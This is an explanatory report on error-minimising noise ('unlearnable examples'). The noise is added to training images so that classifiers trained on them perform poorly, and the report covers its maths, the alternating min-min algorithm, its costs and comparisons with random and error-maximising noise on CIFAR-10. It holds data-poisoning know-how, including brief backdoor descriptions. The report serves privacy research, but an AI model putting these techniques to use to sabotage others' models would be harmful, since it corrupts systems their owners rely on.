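# Error-Minimising Noise: Making Training Data Unlearnable

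## Background: how training uses data, and what it means to poison it

Error-minimising noise is a small change to training images, usually too faint to notice, that makes a model trained on them perform badly on ordinary images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a way for people to keep their photos out of other people's machine-learning models. The noise is meant to make a photo useless for training, but it does not encrypt the photo or stop anyone from downloading it. In one of the paper's main tests, a standard image classifier that reaches about 95% accuracy after training on clean images got between 16% and 20% after training on altered ones. Researchers call images treated this way "unlearnable data", although the treatment is not guaranteed to work.

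An invisible change to an image can do a surprising amount of damage. The explanation starts with how training uses an image.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in the pixel values of an image and puts out a score for each class: cat, truck and so on. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training the classifier takes examples, which are images paired with their correct labels, and a measure of how wrong the classifier is on each. That measure is the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

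$$L = -\ln p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label $y$. If the model puts 99% on the correct label, the loss is 0.01. If it puts 10% on each of ten classes, the loss is 2.30, and if it puts only 1% on the correct one, 4.61.

Training pushes the loss down. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program takes a handful of examples, computes the gradient, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

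$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for the step size. The program then takes the next handful of examples. One full pass through the training set is called an epoch.

For example, *Training a Classifier* (2017), a tutorial for the widely used programming library PyTorch, trains a small network on 50,000 images, four at a time. The network's average loss over the first 8,000 images is 2.171, barely better than assigning equal probability to all ten classes. By the end of the second epoch, the loss is 1.307, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 27% on the correct label. The trained network correctly labels 56% of 10,000 images not used in training, compared with 10% for random guessing.

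A classifier needs to be accurate on images it has not seen before. Low loss on the training set doesn't guarantee this, because a large network can memorise its examples. Clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered, unseen images that the model classifies correctly, is therefore the measure to use when someone has tampered with the training images. The lower it is, the better the noise has protected the data.

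When a model already classifies an example with near-certainty, the example's loss and gradient are both close to zero, so training on it hardly changes the weights. Huang and colleagues started from that fact. They reasoned that if noise brings an image's loss down to almost nothing, a model should learn almost nothing from the image. With the weights held fixed, the gradient can also be calculated for the pixels. It then gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and a program can use it to find tiny changes to the image that raise or lower the loss. Error-minimising noise is made by taking many such steps, each chosen to lower the loss.

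### CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and the noise bound

Most experiments on unlearnable data use the same small dataset as the tutorial, CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky, who built it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes it in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. 50,000 images are for training and 10,000 for testing. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so a model that guesses at random, or always gives the same answer, scores about 10%. A typical phone photo has roughly ten thousand times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the results should be read with some care, although Huang and colleagues also ran tests on larger pictures from 100 classes of ImageNet, a much bigger collection.

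The usual model is ResNet-18, a network from 2016 with 18 layers of adjustable weights. It slides small filters over the picture to detect patterns. Extra connections let signals skip some of the layers, which makes a deep network easier to train. Huang and colleagues got about 95% clean test accuracy from it on unaltered CIFAR-10. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, got 92% from the same network and dataset with a different training recipe. A drop in accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with the clean figure from the same paper.

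Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Each number takes up one byte, so it is a whole number from 0 to 255. The noise bound, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the most that any of these numbers may change. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the noise, the altered image is $x' = x + \delta$, with

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

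where the symbol on the left means the largest single change anywhere in the image. The usual bound is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The bound limits how far each number moves and puts no limit on how many of them move. All 3,072 can shift at once, with 17 possible shifts for each (from minus 8 to plus 8), and that leaves room for an enormous number of different patterns.

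Huang and colleagues bound the noise because they want an unlearnable selfie to remain usable as a profile picture. They took the bound of 8/255 from earlier research on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a finished model misclassify them. Researchers in that field already treated changes of this size as invisible. Liu and colleagues adopt the same figure as "commonly considered imperceptible" and cite Huang and colleagues for it. The bound is a reasonable convention, but noise is easier to spot on a plain sky than in foliage, and researchers do not always keep to it. Huang and colleagues allowed 16/255 on ImageNet, and up to 24/255 in one test against a countermeasure.

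### Poisoning, sorted by aim

Data poisoning means altering training data to damage or steer the resulting model. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies it by the poisoner's goal.

Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy until the model is unusable. The earliest cases come from computer security. According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006, against a system that learned to recognise computer worms. In another early case, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails began to flag legitimate messages as spam.

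Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. A backdoor instead ties a wrong answer to a trigger that the poisoner can later add to any input. In BadNets, a backdoor attack from 2017, the poisoner adds a small patch to some of the training images and relabels them as a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigns any image with that patch to that class and classifies other images normally.

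Only availability poisoning gives anyone a reason not to train on a dataset. Suppose a company has scraped a million photos and wants to know whether they are useful for training. The obvious test is to train a model on them and measure its accuracy on clean images. Targeted poisoning would barely lower that accuracy, and a backdoor is designed to leave it intact, so in either case the company would get a working model and keep the photos. Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as a way to protect data for this reason. Availability poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on clean images, which makes the photos much less useful to the company.

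NIST points out that ordinary performance monitoring usually exposes availability poisoning, because the drop in accuracy is so large. Exposure is a drawback for a saboteur, but it both helps and hurts someone protecting photos. The poisoning has to be noticed to work as a deterrent, but a company that notices it also knows that it should start cleaning the data.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, separate unlearnable data from availability poisoning mainly by intent, which is protection in the one case and sabotage in the other. (They also separate it from machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular examples from a model after training.) The mathematics is the same whatever the intent. The ideal noise solves

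$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_t}\big[L(f_{\theta^*}(x),y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training on altered images $x_i + \delta_i$, which produces a model $f$ with weights $\theta^*$. The left-hand part is the search for the noise that maximises that model's average loss on clean test data $\mathcal{D}_t$. The labels $y_i$ stay correct, so this is what NIST calls clean-label poisoning. This search is hard because evaluating even one candidate for the noise requires training a whole network.

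Protection and sabotage use the same mathematics, and papers disagree about who the attacker is. Huang and colleagues call the person who adds the noise the "defender". Liu and colleagues do the same and call the party that trains on the data the "attacker", but they also call older noise-making methods "attacks". *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), a paper on copyright protection, calls adding the noise a "data availability attack" and the model its "victim". In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) use both "attacks" and "defenses" for techniques that undo the noise, sometimes for the same technique. The method itself also has several names, including "delusive attacks" and "generalization attacks". To avoid confusion, this report calls the person protecting the data the data owner and the party who trains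 a model on it the trainer.

### Where the idea came from

Early research on poisoning dealt with simple models, where researchers could calculate how one training example changes the result. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a type of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. They trained it on 100 images to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. Then they added a copy of an existing digit, gave it the wrong label, and changed its pixels step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's error on a separate set of images. That single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Changing only the label raised it much less.

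This attack was far from a practical way to protect photos. The crafted digit had a false label and had visibly changed, with the 7 starting to look like a 1. The poisoner also knew the learning algorithm and the other training data. Deep networks proved harder to damage. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier attempts to poison them lowered accuracy only slightly, and often used images that looked obviously wrong.

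In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) altered every training example very slightly, whereas earlier poisoners had tried to alter as few examples as possible. They had in mind a use already close to data protection, in which an organisation releases internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it. They trained one network to produce the noise and a second, imaginary classifier to learn from the noisy images, and adjusted the first to make the second fail on clean images. This went through 500 rounds, each with a fresh classifier, which gives some idea of how much computation the formula above takes in practice.

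On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.032 (about 8/255), clean test accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On handwritten digits, with a much looser bound of 0.3, it fell from 99.32% to 0.25%. A model that had learned nothing about the ten digits would still be right about 10% of the time by chance, so a model at 0.25% must have learned something incorrect, which "unlearnable" describes poorly.

Public concern about the use of face photos gave the research its present purpose. Huang and colleagues cite the journalist Kashmir Hill's 2020 report on Clearview AI, a company that had built a face-search service from photos on the web, and research from the same year on image datasets made without the consent of the people in them. They also credit Fawkes, a 2020 tool that alters face photos to mislead recognition systems, as a first attempt at the same goal. Their own contribution was a general method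 that did not depend on faces, and a much simpler target for the noise. They minimised the training loss instead of trying to maximise the eventual test error directly. Li and colleagues date the field of unlearnable data from Huang and colleagues' paper.

### What the data owner can and cannot do

Huang and colleagues assume that the data owner has full access to their own images and can alter them within the noise bound, but only once, before release. The owner cannot see or change the rest of the training set and has no control over training, including the choice of network. They therefore have to compute the noise on a model of their own, called a surrogate model, and hope it works on others. In Liu and colleagues' description of the same setup, the trainer has all the altered images but neither the clean originals nor the noise by itself.

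These terms give the trainer the important advantage of acting later. The noise in an image posted in 2021 never changes, so a trainer in 2026 can use any countermeasure published since.

The owner also has to know, or guess, which label the trainer will attach to the image, because the noise lowers the loss for a particular label. This is not much of a problem in face recognition, where the label is the person. The label is less obvious for a holiday photo, which one trainer might label "beach" and another "dog".

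Some of the experiments exceed these limits. The fall from 95% to below 20% comes from a test in which Huang and colleagues added noise to every training image, which an owner with access only to their own photos could not do. They describe this as an extreme case, and then tested noise on only part of the training set because they reasoned that only some web users would protect their pictures.

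## How error-minimising noise is computed

### Why the owner's real goal is out of reach

The previous section gave a formula for the owner's ideal noise. To search for that noise by gradient, a program has to know how a tiny change to one training pixel alters the finished model's loss on clean test images. The pixel has no direct effect on that loss. It affects the weights that training arrives at, and those weights affect the test loss, so the calculation has two factors:

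$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial \delta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \delta}$$

The first factor is an ordinary gradient of a trained model, which any machine-learning library can compute. The second is hard to compute. It measures how the final weights would have differed if the training images had been slightly different.

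One way to improve the noise is to trace the training run backwards, update by update. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that each step of improvement would require going back through the entire run. Training a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images takes about 23,000 updates. Storing the weights after each update would take about a terabyte, not counting anything else the calculation needs.

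The other way is to ignore the history and ask how the lowest point of the training loss shifts when the images change. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out the formula:

$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial \theta\,\partial \delta}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight. Biggio and colleagues could use this kind of calculation for their single poisoned digit because a support vector machine is a small and well-behaved model. But for a ResNet-18, the table would have more than 100 trillion entries. Lu and colleagues also cite evidence that estimates based on this formula are inaccurate for neural networks.

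Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, treat the problem as a game in which the owner moves first and the trainer responds. They proved that a best choice of noise exists if the weights stay within fixed limits and the loss functions are continuous, but the proof doesn't show how to find it. They also had trouble maximising cross-entropy. It has no upper limit, so the maximisation has no natural stopping point and the gradients can grow out of control.

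### Two minimisations of one loss

Huang and colleagues gave up on the test loss and substituted something a program can calculate directly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f'_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

In the min-min objective, the inner minimisation adjusts the noise on each image, within the noise bound, to minimise the loss of the surrogate model $f'_\theta$ on that image. The outer minimisation adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the same loss. The objective doesn't include clean test images, and it has a lower bound of zero because cross-entropy can't be negative.

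Lu and colleagues show that the min-min objective is close in form to the owner's original goal. They first replace the loss on clean test images in the owner's problem with the loss on the altered training images. The owner then picks noise to raise that loss while the trainer picks weights to lower it. Changing the owner's maximum to a minimum gives the min-min objective.

With that last change, the owner looks for a low loss instead of a high one. This relies on the idea from the previous section that a model learns almost nothing from an image with almost no loss. That idea is an intuition about training that nobody derived from the owner's goal, and the objective doesn't guarantee that the model will do badly on clean images.

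Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, observe that most earlier methods did not constrain performance on clean images. They add a term to their objective that pushes the surrogate's predictions on clean images towards uniform guessing. Lu and colleagues write that the min-min objective "does not reflect the true influence of an attack on clean test data". They tested this by adding a small batch of images with error-minimising noise to an otherwise clean CIFAR-10 training set, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 94.76%. Their own method, which approximates the original goal with second derivatives, lowered it to 89.41% but took 162 hours to run instead of 8.4.

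That was a hard test for the method, which aims to make the images carrying its noise useless, because the trainer still had all the clean ones. The substitute min-min objective does well when every training image carries the noise, and the case for it rests on results like the following. Three other groups ran the method on CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the noised images. For accuracy on clean test images, Fang and colleagues report 13.20%, Fowl and colleagues 19.85% and Liu and colleagues 24.82%, compared with 19.93% for the sample-wise noise in the original paper.

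### One step by hand

An image with two pixels is enough to show how the noise gets its shape. Suppose the surrogate computes the score

$$s = 2x_1 - x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the pixel values, and a positive score favours the label $+1$. The image is $x = (0.50, 0.40)$ and its correct label is $+1$. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. The score is 0.60, so the loss is 0.437.

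Raising the first pixel raises the score and lowers the loss. Raising the second does the opposite. The gradient of the loss with respect to the two pixels is $(-0.71, +0.35)$, and Huang and colleagues use only the signs of these numbers:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f'(x'_t),y))\big)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ means clipping, which sets any pixel that has changed by more than the noise bound back to the bound. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD) and comes from research on adversarial examples.

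With a step of 0.1, the first pixel goes up and the second goes down, which gives $(0.60, 0.30)$. The score rises to 0.90 and the loss falls to 0.341. Someone making an adversarial example would change the minus sign in the formula to a plus. The image would become $(0.40, 0.50)$, with a score of 0.30 and a loss of 0.554.

A second minimising step gives $(0.70, 0.20)$. If the noise bound is 0.15, clipping brings this back to $(0.65, 0.25)$, where the loss is 0.300. Further steps end at the same point because the signs of this gradient never change. In a deep network, the signs can change as the image changes, which is a reason to take many small steps instead of one large one.

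The noise also shrinks the gradient for the surrogate's two weights. The gradient's length is 0.227 on the original image, 0.194 after one step and 0.181 at the bound, so training on this image would now move the weights about a fifth less.

A fifth is not much protection, but real images have many more pixel values. If a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights that average 0.1 in size, shifting each value by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score adds about 9.6 to it. A loss that started at 0.437 would fall to about 0.00004, even though each change is too small to see.

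### The full loop

The hand-worked example kept the surrogate's weights fixed. In the full procedure, which Huang and colleagues print as Algorithm 1, the weights and the noise take turns. The surrogate begins with random weights. Each round then has three parts:

1. The program trains the surrogate for $M$ steps. At each step it takes the next batch of images, adds the current noise to them and updates the weights, leaving the noise alone.
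2. The program freezes the weights and goes through the images. It updates the noise with $T$ signed-gradient steps per image and clips it to the noise bound.
3. The program measures how many of the noised images the surrogate gets wrong. If the error rate is below a chosen threshold, it stops. Otherwise it starts another round.

The owner keeps the noise, adds it to the images and publishes them. The surrogate has no further use.

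The CIFAR-10 settings differ between the two forms of noise. Huang and colleagues' paper gives most of them, and the commands on their code page match the paper.

| Setting | Class-wise noise | Sample-wise noise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of noise patterns | 10 | 50,000 |
| Training images used to compute them | 20% | all |
| Surrogate steps per round ($M$) | 10 | 10 |
| Noise steps per image per round ($T$) | 1 | 20 |
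| Step size ($\alpha$) | 0.8/255 | 0.8/255 |
| Error rate at which the loop stops | 10% | 1% |
| Cost compared with normal training | about 10% | about 60% |

The step size is 0.8, a tenth of the noise bound of 8. Sample-wise noise takes twenty steps per round, enough to move it the full distance of 16 from the lowest allowed shift (−8) to the highest (+8). The surrogate gets more training between noise updates on datasets with more classes, so $M$ is 20 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 100 for the ImageNet pictures.

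The stopping rule measures the surrogate's error on noised training images, so the loop ends when the noise has made those images easy to classify. The program never checks whether a model trained on them would fail on clean images. The owner has to train a second model to find that out. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023), which adapts the loop to written text, partly addresses this by also evaluating the model on test data during the loop and stopping when its test scores no longer change.

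Many later methods keep the alternation but change the steps within a round. *SoK* (2026), a survey, lists versions that add adversarial noise or random image changes to the inner step so that the error-minimising noise still works under more kinds of training.

### Why the surrogate gets so little training

The surrogate gets only ten weight updates per round. With a common batch size of 128, it would train on 1,280 images, less than 3% of the training set, before the noise changes.

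Training the surrogate and updating the noise both lower the same loss, so either could minimise it alone. A ResNet-18 has enough weights to fit all 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. If the program trained the surrogate to that point first, the loss would be close to zero with no noise at all. This would be a very good solution to the min-min objective, but it would leave the data unprotected. The stopping rule wouldn't detect the problem, because the error rate would be low whether the cause was the noise or what the surrogate had learned from the clean images.

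Huang and colleagues therefore limit the surrogate's training, so that most of the reduction in loss has to come from the noise. After ten updates the surrogate has learned little about the images, and its loss is still high. They then optimise the noise on every image for 20 steps to lower that loss. In the next round the surrogate trains on the noised images and begins to rely on the noise patterns, which makes those patterns more effective at lowering its loss. The match between pattern and label gets stronger with each round.

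The reported amount of computation suggests that the loop for sample-wise noise ends after two or three rounds. That amount is 60% of a normal CIFAR-10 run, which lasts 60 epochs in the paper, so it is equivalent to 36 epochs. Each round takes 20 noise steps on every image, which is about as much work as 20 epochs. By this rough arithmetic, the surrogate has had 20 or 30 weight updates in total when the loop ends, compared with about 23,000 in a normal run.

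In *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022) skipped the surrogate's training altogether. They gave the surrogate random weights, never updated them, and trained a second network to produce error-minimising noise for it. They report that the noise remains competitive with that of Feng and colleagues, and that their method is faster and simpler to train. Liu, Wang and Gao object that the approach has no theoretical guarantee and rests on the conjecture that a random network supplies an arbitrary link between images and labels for the noise to exploit.

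*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) describes the opposite extreme, in which loss-minimising noise is computed on a fixed model that has already finished training on clean data, with either one pattern per image or one per class. Here too there is no alternation. The weights never change, so only the noise can reduce the loss, and the signed steps change the pixels by the full step size however small the gradient has become. The restriction on the surrogate's training therefore applies to the alternating loop, not to surrogates in general.

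### Whether the procedure is bi-level

Huang and colleagues describe their objective as bi-level optimisation, a term that usually refers to a problem nested inside another with a different aim. The owner's original goal has this structure, because training lowers one loss and the owner uses the outcome to raise another. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that error-minimising noise is a single min-min problem rather than a bi-level one, and that the program solves it by alternating between the two sets of variables.

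They are right, and the way other papers write the objective supports them. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reverses the formula above, putting the noise in the outer minimisation and the model in the inner one. Both versions have the same solutions, because the order of two minimisations of the same quantity makes no difference. If one of them were a maximisation, swapping them could change the answer.

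In the second part of each round the weights are frozen, so the program picks the noise that suits the surrogate as it is. It doesn't calculate how the weights would respond to that noise in later training, as a formal bi-level method does. Li, Xu and colleagues designed such a method for pretrained models. They copy the surrogate, train the copy for several more steps on the noised images, and use it to decide how the noise should change. This takes more computation, because every noise update requires its own short training run.

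The original noise is still just as effective against the networks in the original tests. But its success can't be explained by its having solved the owner's real problem, even approximately.

### One pattern per class or one per image

For sample-wise noise, the loop runs the 20 steps on each image separately, so each image gets its own pattern. For CIFAR-10, this produces 50,000 patterns of 3,072 numbers each, or about 154 million numbers in total.

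Class-wise noise needs only ten patterns, one per class, and the program builds each one up over many images. For the cat pattern, it adds the current pattern to the first cat image, takes one signed-gradient step and stores the result as the new pattern, then repeats this with the next cat image. If most of the steps raise the value at some pixel, they add up until the pattern reaches the noise bound there. If the steps go in different directions, they mostly cancel out. Huang and colleagues take only one step per image to keep the pattern from fitting any particular image too closely.

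Because a class-wise pattern only has to suit a class in general, such as cats, 20% of the training images, about a thousand per class, are enough to compute noise for the whole dataset. An owner can also add the stored pattern to a new photo straight away, whereas sample-wise noise has to be calculated again for each photo. Fowl and colleagues raise a related objection, that the alternating loop needs the entire training set at once. A social media company receives its users' photos one after another and can't wait until it has them all.

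Using one pattern for a whole class is convenient, but anyone who obtains both the original and the altered version of one photo can subtract them to recover that pattern. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer a separate pattern for every image.

Algorithm 1 also assumes that the owner has the images the trainer will use, which conflicts with the paper's description of what an owner can see. Huang and colleagues say that the noise should ideally come from a different dataset, and they tested this with class-wise noise. They shrank ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels, computed patterns for them with a ResNet-18, and paired each CIFAR-10 class with an ImageNet class that looked similar. Horses got the zebra pattern, deer the ox pattern, and birds the hummingbird pattern. Three networks trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images ended at around 10% clean test accuracy, the level of random guessing,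 although they learned some useful features during the first epoch. An owner can apparently compute the noise from public images of roughly the right kind.

### What the computation costs

Huang and colleagues estimate that protecting all of CIFAR-10 takes roughly 10% of normal training time with class-wise noise and 60% with sample-wise noise. They describe this as far less than training a model on the data takes, which is fair for class-wise noise but overstates the saving for sample-wise noise.

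Reported times for computing the noise vary widely. Liu and colleagues needed about 1,650 seconds (27 minutes) for CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues report 8.4 hours with a ResNet-18 and 2.2 hours with a smaller network. Different hardware and settings can easily produce such gaps, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, error-minimising noise is one of the faster methods that use a deep network as the surrogate. A later version built to withstand adversarial training took them about 15 hours, and a method that computes adversarial examples on a fixed model took 11 hours. Their own method took 41 seconds, because its surrogate is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Fowl and colleagues estimate that Feng and colleagues' earlier approach takes five to seven days on a graphics processor, even for simple datasets.

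Someone with a few hundred photos needs a suitable set of images, a graphics processor and some knowledge of machine learning, or a service that does the work for them. These requirements are more of an obstacle than the time the computation takes.

### Patches, mixtures and a different optimiser

Huang and colleagues also changed the standard method in several ways to see how much of it is essential. Most of these tests use class-wise noise on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 as the trainer's model.

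Class-wise noise can be varied in three ways. In the first, the noise covers only a square patch of the image. At each step of the computation, the program picks a random patch and changes only the pixels inside it. Afterwards, it places the finished patch at a random position in each training image. In the second, each image gets one of two separately computed patterns for its class, picked at random. This imitates different people protecting their photos with different noise, or owners switching to a new set after the old one leaks. In the third, the program adds random noise to the class pattern.

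The table gives the clean test accuracy for each, where lower means better protection. The right-hand column gives the accuracy when the trainer also uses Fast AutoAugment, which varies the training images with a preset recipe of changes to contrast, brightness, sharpness and rotation.

| Noise | Ordinary training | With Fast AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image (32 × 32) | 16.42% | 22.89% |
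| Patch of 24 × 24 | 26.42% | 50.60% |
| Patch of 16 × 16 | 19.19% | 36.69% |
| Patch of 8 × 8 | 87.23% | 90.66% |
| One of two class patterns | 25.41% | 56.20% |
| Class pattern plus random noise | 14.94% | 30.40% |

A 16 by 16 patch of noise covers a quarter of the image and is nearly as effective as noise covering the whole image. An 8 by 8 patch covers a sixteenth and loses most of the effect.

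Oddly, the 16 by 16 patch protects better than the 24 by 24 one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the image changes more often leave a smaller patch intact. That might also apply to the ordinary column, since their standard training already shifts, crops, flips and rotates the images. But the paper gives a single figure for each setting, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

Using two patterns per class weakens the protection somewhat, and weakens it more against Fast AutoAugment. Huang and colleagues note that adding more patterns per class would eventually turn the mixture into sample-wise noise.

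Under ordinary training, the mixture in the last row appears to improve on the plain class pattern with almost no extra computation, since the added noise is random. However, each of the two patterns can shift a pixel by up to 8/255, so their sum can shift it by up to 16/255, and the paper doesn't mention clipping the sum. If it wasn't clipped, the comparison between 14.94% and 16.42% isn't quite fair, because the mixture had a looser bound than the plain class pattern.

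The remaining variant changes how the program searches for the noise. Instead of taking signed steps and clipping them, it minimises

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L\big(f'(x+\delta),y\big)$$

where the first term is the sum of the squared pixel changes and $c$ is 1. A large change now has to pay for itself with a lower loss, but no pixel has a fixed limit. Huang and colleagues call this variant L-BFGS, after the optimisation method that an early paper on adversarial examples used with a similar formula. They actually ran it with Adam, a common rule for choosing step sizes. They used it to make sample-wise noise, with 200 noise steps and 100 surrogate steps per round in place of 20 and 10. The noise still made CIFAR-10 unlearnable, though it was slightly less effective than the standard version. The signed steps are therefore a cheap and convenient choice, and other ways of lowering the loss can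 produce noise that works too.

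## How it differs from random and error-maximising noise

Making error-minimising noise requires a surrogate model and much more computation than making random noise. *Better Safe Than Sorry* reports that generating random patterns for CIFAR-10 took 0.1 minutes, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for noise computed on a trained network. The loop described in the previous section is therefore only worth running if it protects photos better than random noise does.

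Some random noise ruins a model and some has no effect, depending mainly on whether every image of a class gets the same noise.

### What "random" can mean

Sample-wise random noise consists of new random numbers for every image, each between −8/255 and +8/255, added to the pixel values. It barely affects training. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) got 94.11% clean test accuracy from a ResNet-18 trained on images with random noise, compared with 94.45% for unaltered images. Fowl and colleagues measured a larger drop, from 94.56% to 90.52%, but the resulting model was still good.

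With class-wise random noise, the owner draws only ten sets of random numbers, one per class, and adds the same set to every image in a class. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, this noise lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.62% to 10.12%, which is the level of guessing. A single altered image looks no different from one with random noise drawn for that image only.

Random poisoning can also mean assigning random labels and leaving the pixels unchanged. Someone posting photos can't do this, because the trainer attaches the labels. It also does surprisingly little damage. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports over 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for every clean one. The network can still learn the correct label because the wrong ones are spread evenly across the other classes. Ten labels drawn at random from ten classes include the correct one once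 on average, so of eleven labels for a cat picture, about two are "cat" and about one belongs to each other class.

Replacing correct labels does more harm, at least when the trainer isn't prepared for it. In *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026), an ordinary network reaches 70.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels are flipped, while a larger network trained with a method designed for wrong labels reaches 92.48%. Trainers can also estimate how many labels are wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measured how often a trained model's prediction differed from the label on held-out CIFAR-10 images, and this rate was within four percentage points of the true share of wrong labels in the training set. Unlearnable data keeps its correct labels, so these methods have no wrong labels to find or correct.

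### Why repetition matters

A little arithmetic shows why ten repeated patterns do what 50,000 separate ones can't. Take a pattern of 3,072 values, each either +8/255 or −8/255 at random. To measure how similar two patterns are, multiply them value by value and add up the results. When a pattern is multiplied by itself, every product is positive:

$$\delta\cdot\delta = 3072\times\left(\frac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 3.02$$

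With two independent patterns, about half the products are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The sum is zero on average, and it typically misses zero by

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\left(\frac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 0.055$$

The match between a pattern and itself is therefore about 55 times as strong as a typical chance match between two patterns. Drawing the values from the whole range between −8/255 and +8/255 makes both numbers smaller but leaves the ratio the same.

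Neural networks are built from weighted sums of this kind. If every cat image carries the same pattern, weights that match the pattern add about 3.02 to each one's cat score. The underlying picture also shifts the sum, but only by about 0.43 in either direction, because CIFAR-10 pixel values typically lie about 0.25 from their average on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern's contribution is seven times as large, so a weighted sum over the whole image easily detects a pattern that a person can't see.

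Training finds these weights because its updates accumulate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, and a pattern shared by all of them pushes the weights the same way each time. If each image has its own random noise, the pushes mostly cancel. The average of 5,000 independent patterns has values about 70 times smaller than those of a single pattern. Multiplying this average by one of the 5,000 patterns gives about 0.0006, with a typical chance variation of 0.0008, so this average can't detect even the noise in the training images. Independent noise also carries no information about the label, so the network lowers its loss by learning what cats look like.

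Sample-wise error-minimising noise makes the model fail without breaking this rule. Each image gets its own pattern, but patterns within a class have a lot in common because they all come from the same surrogate and lower the loss for the same label. Yu and colleagues showed that a weighted sum can sort the patterns by class (see the next section).

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues compared random, error-maximising and error-minimising noise in both forms. For each kind, they added the noise to every CIFAR-10 training image, trained a ResNet-18 and tracked its clean test accuracy at each epoch. To make the error-maximising noise, they ran 20 PGD steps that raised the loss of an already trained ResNet-18.

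Random and error-maximising noise stopped the network from learning only when all images in a class shared one pattern, not when each image had its own, and even then not immediately. Class-wise random noise took full effect only after about the fifteenth epoch, so a trainer who stopped at that point would have a useful model. Accuracy under class-wise error-maximising noise peaked at about 50%. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy below 23% throughout training, whether the patterns were per image or per class.

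They concluded that, among sample-wise noises, error-minimising noise was "the only effective noise that can make training examples unlearnable". This was a fair reading of their experiments, but it no longer held after Fowl and colleagues published much stronger sample-wise error-maximising noise later in 2021.

The table combines results from several papers. Each figure is the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 at the end of training on CIFAR-10, with a noise bound of 8/255.

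| Noise | One pattern per image | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.11%, Zhu and colleagues | 10.12%, *Better Safe Than Sorry* |
| Error-maximising | 6.25%, Fowl and colleagues | 9.40%, *Better Safe Than Sorry* |
| Error-minimising | 19.93%, Huang and colleagues | 16.42%, Huang and colleagues |

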